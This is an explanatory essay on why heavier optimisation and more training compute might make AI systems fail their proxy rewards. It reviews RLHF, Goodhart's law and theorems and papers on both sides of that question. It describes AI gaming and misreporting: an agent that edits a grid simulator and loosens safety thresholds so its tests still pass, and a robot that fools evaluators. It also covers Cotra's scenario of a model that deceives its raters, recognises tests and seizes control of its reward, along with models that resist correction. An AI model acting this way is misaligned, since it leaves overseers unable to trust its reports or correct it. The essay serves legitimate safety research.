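# Why more optimisation and more training compute may make AI systems fail their proxy rewards

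## Proxy rewards, optimisation pressure and compute

A proxy reward is a measurable score that developers train an AI system to raise because they cannot directly measure what they want from it. For example, developers who want true and useful answers may train the system on ratings from paid readers. The true reward is how well an answer serves the developers' actual aim. The proxy and true rewards agree reasonably well at the start of training, or the developers would have chosen a different proxy. The worry is that they may agree less once training has raised the proxy score far above its starting point.

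Some researchers argue that harder optimisation makes a system more likely to score well on its proxy reward while failing at the real aim, and that the growing amount of compute used to train AI systems therefore adds to the risk. Others reply that the quality of the proxy reward determines the outcome, because a good one remains reliable under heavy optimisation and a bad one fails early. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how training works and what the compute is used for.

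### Training a language model

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of a word. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed the network a huge amount of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. The average error on this task is the pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text, and notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A pretrained model has learned a great deal, but it only continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions like it.

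Developers therefore fine-tune the model on answers that people wrote as demonstrations. Good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is no single correct answer to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning (RL) from human feedback builds on that fact:

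1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons.

2. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to predict the choices people made. The result is the reward model. In the standard version, the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the gap between their two scores, through the formula 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). A gap of zero means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance and a gap of 2 means 88%.

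3. The model in training writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy, because it amounts to a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

The last step needs no person to read the answers, which is what makes it affordable on a large scale.

An ordinary program can grade some tasks. It runs the policy's code against a set of tests, or compares the policy's final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A task packaged with such an automatic grader is an RL environment. Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describe these environments as central to how the leading AI companies now train their models.

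### Why each score is only a proxy

People who compare answers often disagree, and some know the subject better than others. The reward model reduces all their judgements to one number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that this compression best preserves features that are easy to learn and regularly won approval, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting. A policy can produce more of either even when the rest of its answer is wrong.

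A reward model can still have this problem even if it is highly accurate on fresh comparisons. Those comparisons cover answers that an earlier version of the policy wrote, and training changes what the policy writes. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the particular answers that optimisation steers the policy towards, some of which were rare or absent in the reward model's training data.

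Some developers save money by using another language model to make the comparisons. The score is then a proxy for that model's approximation of human preferences, and Wang and colleagues note that it inherits the model's blind spots.

Automatic checks don't depend on anyone's taste, but they cover only part of what matters. A test suite runs a program on a limited set of inputs, so a program that returns the right results for only those inputs will pass. A maths checker that looks only at the final number gives a lucky guess with invented working the same mark as a valid derivation. Such checks also don't measure helpfulness, safety or tone. Human-preference scores tend to be noisier than automatic checks but much broader, and both can give high marks to outputs that don't deserve them.

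### Shortfall and overoptimisation

Suppose readers tend to prefer longer answers because they usually contain more detail, and a developer trains a model by rewarding word count alone. If someone asks the model how to bake bread, a 50-word recipe omits half the steps and a 200-word recipe includes them all, so the score and the usefulness rise together.

As the recipe grows from 200 to 500 words, the model adds remarks on flour and storage. These help the reader a little, but the score climbs as fast as before. This is a shortfall, meaning that the true reward rises by less than the increase in the proxy reward would lead us to expect. At 3,000 words the reader can no longer find the oven temperature. The score is higher than ever, but the recipe is worse than it was at 200 words. This is overoptimisation, meaning that further optimisation raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.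 Shortfall and overoptimisation are both kinds of proxy failure.

In a shortfall, extra optimisation brings the developer little benefit but does no harm, and the developer can correct for the problem by discounting the score. In overoptimisation, each step past the best stopping point makes the product worse, and the developer cannot tell from the score when that point has passed. Much of the dispute over optimisation is about which of these occurs in practice, and how soon.

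The field's vocabulary tends to obscure the distinction. Liu and colleagues call it reward hacking when a high proxy reward comes without a correspondingly high true reward, so the true reward only has to fall short. Wang and colleagues require the true reward to get worse. The claim that optimisation leads to reward hacking is therefore much weaker in Liu's survey than in Wang's. The term is most useful for behaviour that earns a high proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in the proxy instead of doing the task. A program that recognises the test inputs and prints stored answers is a clear case, and padding a recipe is a milder one.

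### Goodhart's law and its four variants

These problems are usually called Goodhart's law, a term that comes from monetary policy. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist who spent many years at the Bank of England, wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates the idea with wedding rings. Sales of rings might predict births a year or so later. If a government that wanted fewer births restricted ring sales, couples would marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and the correlation would disappear. The correlation was real, but it depended on the habits and institutions of a period when nobody was using ring sales to control births.

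The popular version of the law, that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it, is broader and gives no reason why. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that can each produce the effect:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest scores means choosing partly for lucky errors. No inexact measure escapes this. In their simplest model, with bell-shaped error, a higher score still goes with a higher expected true value, which makes the result a shortfall.

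- Extremal: very high scores occur under conditions unlike those in which anyone checked the proxy. An instrument that measures wind speed well in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm beyond its design limits.

- Causal: the act of raising the proxy breaks the link that made it informative. A teacher who alters the marks raises them without teaching anybody anything.

- Adversarial: another agent with goals of its own games the measure. The standard illustration, possibly a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

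The recipe example can show all of these. The longest of many drafts may be long because it happened to ramble (regressional). A 3,000-word recipe lies far outside the range in which longer recipes tended to be better (extremal). Padding adds words without the detail that once made length a sign of quality (causal). The adversarial variant also requires a model that acts on beliefs about what its grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. Researchers call this behaviour reward-seeking.

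Manheim and Garrabrant also say that the importance of these effects depends on how much power is used to optimise the proxy, and that this makes them especially critical for AI. Their paper offers categories and simple models but does not measure how fast the effects worsen as that power increases.

### Best-of-n and KL divergence

Measuring that growth requires a scale for optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training or selection favours outputs with a high proxy reward. The simplest way to apply this pressure is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. A model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Setting n to 1 applies no pressure, and raising n applies more.

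Researchers usually measure optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the optimised policy has moved from the starting policy. For each output, the probability under the optimised policy is divided by the probability under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the optimised policy's outputs, measured in nats. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. If a policy kept only a tenth of its original outputs, by probability, and their relative frequencies stayed the same, each remaining output would become ten times as likely and the divergence would be ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

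For best-of-n there is a short formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

It follows from ranking. We can give every possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its score, so that a single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The best draw therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, while a single draw has density 1. The logarithm of the ratio of these densities is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the best of n draws, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of the ratio averages log n − (n − 1)/n.

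| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence | Same divergence as keeping only |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 nats | 1 in 6 of the original outputs |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 1 in 370 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 1 in 22,000 |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that can give only two answers, each with probability one half. However large n is, picking the best of n draws can at most ensure that the better answer is always chosen, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true divergence when the n draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice, which is reasonable to assume for answers of several paragraphs but not for yes-or-no questions.

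Developers also use the KL divergence to limit optimisation in reinforcement learning. They commonly have the algorithm maximise the average proxy reward minus τ times the KL divergence, where τ is a number they choose. The ideal solution multiplies each output's original probability by e^(reward/τ) and rescales the total to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores higher by τ, that one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other, so a smaller τ means more pressure. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't ensure that it moves in a useful direction, since a nat of divergence counts the same whether it comes from padding or from getting the facts right.

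### Three uses of compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* describes the common convention, which adds the operations in pretraining to those in everything done to the model afterwards, including reinforcement learning. The total leaves out some related work, such as training the reward model. It also counts all operations equally, although they relate to proxy rewards in different ways.

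Pretraining uses compute to train a model to predict text. No grader scores the model's answers at this stage, so the compute puts no direct pressure on a proxy reward. It has an indirect influence because a more capable model can produce good answers that a weaker one could not, and perhaps also find exploits that a weaker one would miss. Epoch AI reports that pretraining made up 90–99% of total training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act.

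Reinforcement learning uses compute to optimise a model against a proxy reward. Much of that compute goes into having the model write answers for a grader to mark, which is why Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* calls this stage "inference-heavy" (inference means running a model rather than adjusting it). Even so, the amount of compute is not a measure of how much optimisation pressure the proxy is under. A developer can spend a doubled budget on more passes over the same tasks with the same grader, or on twice as many kinds of task with better graders, and there is little reason to expect the same result. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the shift of spending towards this stage as massive, and that shift is one reason the old worry about proxy rewards has become more pressing.

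Search at the time of use is not part of training compute. In best-of-n, the simplest form, the model writes n answers and the highest-scoring one is kept. Writing 1,000 answers takes about 1,000 times as much compute as writing one, leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and has to be repeated for each prompt. If a proxy reward picks the winner, the search puts optimisation pressure on that proxy just as training would, but the pressure grows slowly with compute. Going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 takes sixty times as much compute and adds 4.1 nats of pressure.

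More training compute can therefore increase the pressure on a proxy reward greatly or hardly at all. The questions are whether more pressure on the proxies in actual use only widens the shortfall or eventually lowers the true reward, and how much of the growth in training compute adds to that pressure.

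## The case that more optimisation makes proxy failure more likely

The argument starts from flaws in rewards, holds that optimisation finds those flaws, and adds that growing compute makes optimisation stronger. Its supporters usually defend one or two steps at a time. Together, the steps are:

1. Every practical reward omits or misjudges something. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare rewards with contracts, which never cover every situation, and call such gaps fundamental and "not merely the result of poor engineering". This is a generalisation from experience.

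2. Optimisation favours high scores wherever they come from. The online essay *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* quotes a common formula, that optimising a proxy U for a goal V "seeks out upward divergence of U from V". Part of this is true by definition, since the algorithm responds only to the score.

3. The stronger the search, the larger the share of high scores that come from the reward's errors. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, write that heavy optimisation increasingly selects models for which the gap between proxy and goal is large. Researchers have proved this for some idealised settings, and it is false in others.

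4. More compute strengthens the search. Wang and colleagues describe reward hacking as something that appears "as models scale and optimization intensifies". This is an empirical bet.

5. Proxy failure therefore becomes more likely unless rewards improve as fast as the search does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, attribute to safety researchers the view that better optimisation "without corresponding advancements" in avoiding or correcting mistaken objectives will amplify the harm that AI does.

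### Can an imperfect reward be safe?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether a proxy can be incomplete but never misleading. They call a proxy unhackable if a change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. A proxy is hackable if the two rewards rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders.

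Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth twice as much to the owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It ignores the kitchen, but a choice of rooms that scores higher is never worse for the owner.

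That safety disappears once the robot can vary how often it cleans each room. Suppose it cleans the attic every day and never cleans the other rooms, so that both rewards equal 1. If it instead cleans the attic nine days in ten and the kitchen every day, the proxy reward falls to 0.9 and the true reward rises to 1.9. The second policy is therefore better under the true reward but worse under the proxy.

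Skalse and colleagues proved that some such disagreement always exists when a policy may choose its actions with any probabilities. The only exceptions are proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and proxies that give every policy the same score. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of those coordinates. Policies with equal expected reward therefore lie on a flat surface, and the surfaces for different reward levels are parallel. If the proxy and the true reward increase in different directions, some small change to the policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

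The result still holds among policies close to the best possible score. It fails if the policy must come from a finite list, because a useful unhackable proxy then always exists. Training a language model adjusts probabilities continuously, so the finite case is a poor match for it.

The proof is complete, but it shows only that hacking is possible. In the paper's words, "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts every disagreement, however small. It also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which optimisation is unlikely to find, such as one where a robot learning to wash dishes happens to solve climate change. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict.

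*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, and reward hacking occurs only when optimisation leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. For example, a model might start with 50-word recipes and be optimised until it writes 3,000-word ones. If the 3,000-word recipes are worse than 200-word ones but still better than the originals, the model is overoptimised, but this definition does not count it as reward hacking.

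### Rewards that leave something out

A theorem needs assumptions about how the world works to show that optimisation will do damage, and not just that it could. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people value L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The reward covers only some of the attributes, and a robot keeps changing the world to increase the reward.

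Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers reward advertising revenue and the quality of engagement but leave out the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Well-being is the hardest of the four to measure. The true reward is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose for illustration that each attribute starts at 4 and cannot fall below zero:

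| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 5.8 | 4 | 11.7 | 19.7 |
| Proxy reward at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early gains are real because the system is using idle resources. Once those resources are in use, the system can raise the proxy reward only by reducing diversity or well-being, and the true reward ends lower than it began.

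Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute, so the proxy reward would not yet be at its maximum.

They also proved that the true reward can fall below any level if two more conditions hold. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to get bad enough to bring the true reward that low. In the table, the true reward stops falling at 14.1 because of the floor of zero.

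These results hold whichever attributes the designers reward and whatever method the robot uses. However, they describe only the point at which the robot has raised the proxy reward as far as it can. They don't establish whether a real training run reaches that point, or whether the true reward peaks early or late.

In this model, people can remedy proxy failure by revising the reward at regular intervals to cover the attributes that currently matter most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this keeps improving the true reward if the robot wastes no resources and moves only a short distance between revisions. A robot with a maximum speed of ε moves at most εδ in an interval of δ, and that distance must be short enough for the current reward to remain a good guide. A robot that works twice as fast may therefore need revisions twice as often. Of the results in this group, this one comes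 closest to formalising the claim that rewards must keep pace with the search.

### Very large spaces of outcomes

Another remedy would be to write a good enough reward in advance. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied how much information that would take if an agent could bring about a vast number of different outcomes. They consider only what they call consequentialist rewards, which score outcomes alone, and exclude rewards that judge actions directly, such as a reward for imitating a person.

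One definition of catastrophe compares a result with what two agents that know nothing about the designer's wishes would produce. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A supremely capable robot with a randomly chosen goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and people would find most such worlds terrible. A result is catastrophic if it is worse than a chosen threshold between these two outcomes.

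The difficulty is that the designer has to fix the reward before knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. The agent then goes for the best-scoring outcome within its reach. If that is to be a safe one, the reward must rank many safe outcomes above the unsafe ones, so that at least one of those at the top turns out to be attainable. Marklund and colleagues proved that the reward must carry at least this much information about what the designer wants:

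(1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome if it tried. D is a KL divergence that grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p is roughly the number of alternative safe outcomes needed.

The size of the bound depends on these two quantities. In the simplest case in the paper, suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe, that one in a million is attainable, and that the designer wants at least an even chance of a safe result. D is then about 4 bits, and the reward needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. The bound is proved, but the prohibitive figure that Marklund and colleagues reach for a coding agent rests on guesses that one outcome, a whole history of prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer might need millions or billions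 of such outcomes.

One example of the danger is an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the software still passes. In this account the risk comes from the agent's competence, because an agent that acted at random would struggle to get even one change to the code accepted.

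The theorem makes demanding assumptions. The agent must know its environment and maximise the proxy reward exactly, nobody can revise the reward later, and the value of one outcome must give no information about the value of any other. The last assumption is unrealistic, since reward models are meant to extend people's judgements to cases they have not rated. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes and none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would remain very large, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. They also leave open whether the result applies to the usual practice of training a system for a limited time and then deploying it unchanged.

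The same paper has a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. No matter how little information the designer can supply, there is some reward and some level of optimisation pressure that together beat the best policy chosen without any information, provided that such policies are not all equally good. A KL penalty limits the pressure, like the one developers use in reinforcement learning. The theorem doesn't identify the right level, but it implies that a poor reward can be useful when optimised moderately and disastrous when optimised fully.

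### From the theorems to trained models

Maier and colleagues apply results of this kind to general-purpose AI. Even with a perfect reward, they argue, there would be a gap between a trained network's behaviour and its objective, because the network has finite capacity, learns from a finite sample and stops training before reaching the best solution. An imperfect reward adds a second gap, between the objective and what the designers want. They argue that strong optimisation can turn these gaps into serious failures.

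How bad the failures get depends on how common very large errors are compared with very large true values. Maier and colleagues cite theorems in which, depending on this balance, harder selection keeps helping, stops helping or does unlimited harm. They call the harmful case a "plausible default" for AI systems because human preferences have many dimensions on which a reward can go wrong, but they do not prove that it applies. They say nobody can calculate beforehand where overoptimisation will begin, because nobody can write down the true goal. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin.

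This argument starts from a network that stops short of its objective, which does not fully fit the theorems above, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worst case requires complete optimisation and Marklund and colleagues assume an exact maximiser. Developers may also be able to detect a breaking point by testing during training, even if nobody can calculate it in advance, provided they have a measure of quality that is independent of the reward. Maier and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for highly capable agents. They expect optimisation to favour agents that resist correction, since staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal. A loss of control would be irreversible.

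Even the claim that stronger searches get more of their high scores from errors needs qualification. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that if a proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, every score is wrong but the ranking is perfect, so optimisation does no harm. A large change to a policy may also take it somewhere the grader is accurate, while a small change may find a nearby exploit. Wahi describes a revised prompt that, with no further training, raised a model's pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge rewarded. The model was no more precise at identifying defects, which was the actual task.

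In a comment on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, a reader raises another problem. As in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated. But on fairly weak assumptions about the errors, choosing it still gives better results on average than choosing less carefully. Overoptimisation requires something more, such as the trade-offs in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model or unusually large errors.

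### Models that understand how they are graded

In the arguments so far, a search finds the errors in a reward by chance. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra (2022) argues that a sufficiently capable model could work out where they are. Cotra imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks, using reinforcement learning from human feedback and other measures of performance. Cotra assumes that companies build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training eventually produces models that can do frontier research, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra doesn't predict that all three assumptions will hold, but uses them to ask what would happen without greater care.

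Alex would come to understand its own training, including the psychology of its human raters, who make systematic mistakes. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by concealing a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. Training would therefore push Alex towards a form of reward-seeking that Cotra calls "playing the training game", which means looking as good as possible to the raters and knowingly going against their intentions when that earns more reward.

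Cotra thinks simple safety measures would change how Alex games its training but would not remove the incentive to do so. If the company hires more thoughtful raters, Alex gets more reward by exploiting the mistakes they still make. If it sets up situations to tempt Alex into bad behaviour, Alex gets more reward by recognising them. Honesty could at best earn as much reward as gaming the training, and only if deception never increased reward anywhere in training.

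In the laboratory, the damage might be limited to flattery and white lies. After deployment, many copies of Alex would do research too fast for people to follow, and at some point they could get the most reward by seizing control of the reward itself. Penalising a failed attempt might only teach Alex to be more patient. Cotra concludes that a takeover is more likely than not if all three assumptions hold.

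No theorem or experiment supports this argument about incentives. Although deception would earn more reward, training may not produce a deceptive model, because it finds some strategies more easily than others. Cotra reports that some people expect honesty to be especially simple to learn, but replies that it would be dangerous to rely on training being powerful enough to transform the world yet too weak to find a strategy that consistently earns more reward.

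### Where compute enters

None of these theorems includes a term for compute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell follow a robot over time, Marklund and colleagues assume an agent that already knows its environment, and Skalse and colleagues only compare policies. Wang and colleagues connect reward hacking with scale, but as part of a hypothesis.

Compute could strengthen the search through more reinforcement learning against the same reward or, as Cotra's argument requires, through a more capable model. A larger model may be better at finding exploits even if it receives no extra reinforcement learning, but the same growth in capability may also give the developer a better grader.

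## The case that the quality of the proxy decides, not the amount of optimisation

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that developers often train AI systems under heavy optimisation pressure, which makes proxy failure more likely, and that this pressure will probably increase if compute keeps growing. The five objections below to this argument from compute accept that rewards have flaws, but each denies a different premise.

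### A reward needs to be right only where the policy goes

If the reward correctly ranks all the outputs the policy can reach, more optimisation only produces better outputs. Supporters of the argument hold that a stronger search gets more of its high scores from the reward's errors, but that is false in this case.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured the distance between two rewards as an angle, which is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. They optimised proxies at various distances from the true reward with increasing pressure, in 30,400 cases set in small simulated worlds. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. Every case covered the same range of pressure, so pressure alone cannot explain why the true reward fell in some cases and not in others.

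Where the proxy's errors occur matters as much as how many there are. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses policies trained with a KL penalty. Under this penalty, an output's probability grows exponentially with its reward, so errors among the highest-scoring outputs matter far more than errors among the lowest.

Suppose an answer's true reward is the share of the starting policy's answers that it beats. One reward model puts the worst half of all answers in reverse order, and another does the same to the best half. Each orders 75% of random pairs correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test could not tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives these average true rewards:

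| KL divergence | No errors | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 nats | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 1.3 nats | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3.6 nats | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

Under heavy optimisation, a reward model's errors among the best half of answers eventually cancel nearly all the benefit of training, while its errors among the worst half do almost no harm. Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model which ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly does nearly as well as a perfect one once optimisation reaches a moderate level.

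The starting policy matters too. Wahi calculated the effect of optimising two proxies over five possible outputs, with the largest error the same size in both. One proxy overrated outputs that the starting policy rarely produced, and optimising it raised the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67 before lowering it to 0.40. The other proxy's largest error was on an output that was already common, and the true reward fell from the start.

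Some errors in a proxy can help training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved for a simplified policy with a single prompt that training can stall for an arbitrarily long time on mediocre outputs that the policy often produces. A proxy that scores those outputs too low can therefore improve the policy faster than the true reward would.

The best reply comes from another theorem in the same paper, which shows that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs have a negligible effect. The threshold for "sufficiently improbable" falls exponentially with the length of training, however, so a flaw that is safe to ignore in a short run may not be safe to ignore in a long one. The dispute therefore depends on whether real reward models still correctly rank the outputs that policies produce after long training.

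### Graders improve along with the models they grade

According to the argument from compute, proxy failure will increase unless rewards improve as fast as optimisation does. Rewards may keep up, because developers build graders from the same kind of model they are training, and a more capable model should be a better judge.

Zhang and colleagues tested one way of using strong models as graders. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote a rubric (a weighted list of criteria for a good answer) for each prompt. A smaller version of GPT-4.1 scored answers against the rubric, and the researchers used the scores to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a much smaller open model.

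The researchers then refined the rubrics by showing GPT-4.1 pairs of excellent answers from other strong models and asking what distinguished them. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring answers to call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Refinement with four varied pairs per prompt raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger version of itself from 21.7% to 34.4% on medical prompts, and from 37.2% to 49.6% on financial ones.

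In longer runs, models trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly. The refined rubrics kept performance high for much longer, although overoptimisation still appeared late in training. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, but separate benchmarks with criteria written by experts showed the same pattern.

One reply is that these graders were far stronger than the model in training, and a company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use as a grader. Better graders may also need more human judgements, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how much reward gain a given number of comparisons can support, whatever the learning method. The outcome depends on whether graders become more accurate on the best outputs as quickly as policies get better at finding the graders' errors. That depends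 partly on whether larger policies overoptimise a fixed reward model sooner.

### Developers stop early and repair the reward

The worst theoretical results concern policies that fully maximise the proxy reward. Developers can intervene long before that. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was meant to grasp objects but instead learned to hold its hand in front of the camera, where it blocked the view of the object and looked to evaluators like a successful grasp. The developers noticed and added thick white lines to the scene so that the human evaluators could judge depth.

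In an example from Neth, built on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, stopping early preserves value. Only happiness and beauty have value, and the proxy counts only happiness. If each starts at 2, total value can rise from 4 to 6 before happiness has to be traded off against beauty, and it then falls to about 4.25 when the proxy reaches its maximum. Stopping at the peak keeps the total at 6, but even full optimisation leaves it slightly higher than at the start. This depends on the starting point, because if happiness and beauty both start at 3, full optimisation reduces the total from 6 to about 4.25.

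Karwowski and colleagues devised a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline, but it sometimes stops too soon and loses true reward that further training would have gained. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also proves that the best policy under a suitably repaired reward cannot beat the starting policy on that reward while doing worse on the true one. This guarantee is much easier to achieve than Skalse and colleagues' standard, which covers every pair of policies.

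Neth objects to stopping early because it is hard to know whether the true reward is rising or falling. The harm may be delayed, or hard to separate from the effects of other events. Early stopping and repair will work if developers have checks, independent of the training reward, that reveal a decline in time to act, including on tasks too hard for people to judge by looking.

### Training on reward need not create a desire for reward

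In Cotra's account, a capable model learns how its raters think and does whatever earns the most reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, denies that reinforcement learning generally produces models that pursue reward for its own sake. In the common methods, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it.

Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens habits of finding rubbish and carrying it to the bin. The robot may later learn that the button controls its training, but it has no habit of pressing it. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and it would then collect less rubbish.

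Turner also rejects the shorter argument that, because training selects for high reward, it must produce a model that wants reward. Training selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as rubbish ending up in the bin. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but most people do not make that their main goal.

If Turner is right, models are less likely to try to seize control of their own reward, as they do at the end of Cotra's scenario. Much of the original worry remains, because a model can learn a habit of exploiting a grader without having reward as a goal.

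The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern replied directly, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has since accepted the narrower point that language models learn about reward in pretraining, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. A telling test would give an ordinarily trained model a choice, in many different settings, between getting the reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting the reward.

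### More reinforcement learning can improve behaviour

More reinforcement learning might make a model safer if developers use it to reward honesty or caution, whereas the argument from compute treats it as more pressure on a flawed score. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*.

They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in twelve domains, including medicine, law and engineering. One conversation required helping someone come off a medication safely, and another required planning a risky firmware update. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response and a list of failures to avoid.

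The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of compute. One received only OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with the new conversations and rewarded the traits. On further conversations of the same kind, the average trait score was 0.607 for the trait-trained model and 0.406 for the model trained only on standard data.

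The researchers then ran both models on 53 evaluations from outside the trait dataset, some public and some internal to OpenAI. The topics included deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of the evaluations, and its average advantage across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. The trait-trained model did no worse on tests of science, mathematics and programming.

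Two further runs tested whether the gains reached domains that the new data did not cover:

- With health conversations only, the model beat the standard one on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by an average of 11.3 points over all 19. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. An improvement on a general measure of misalignment was too small to distinguish from chance.

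- With health and science conversations removed, the model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations, some of which used criteria written by doctors.

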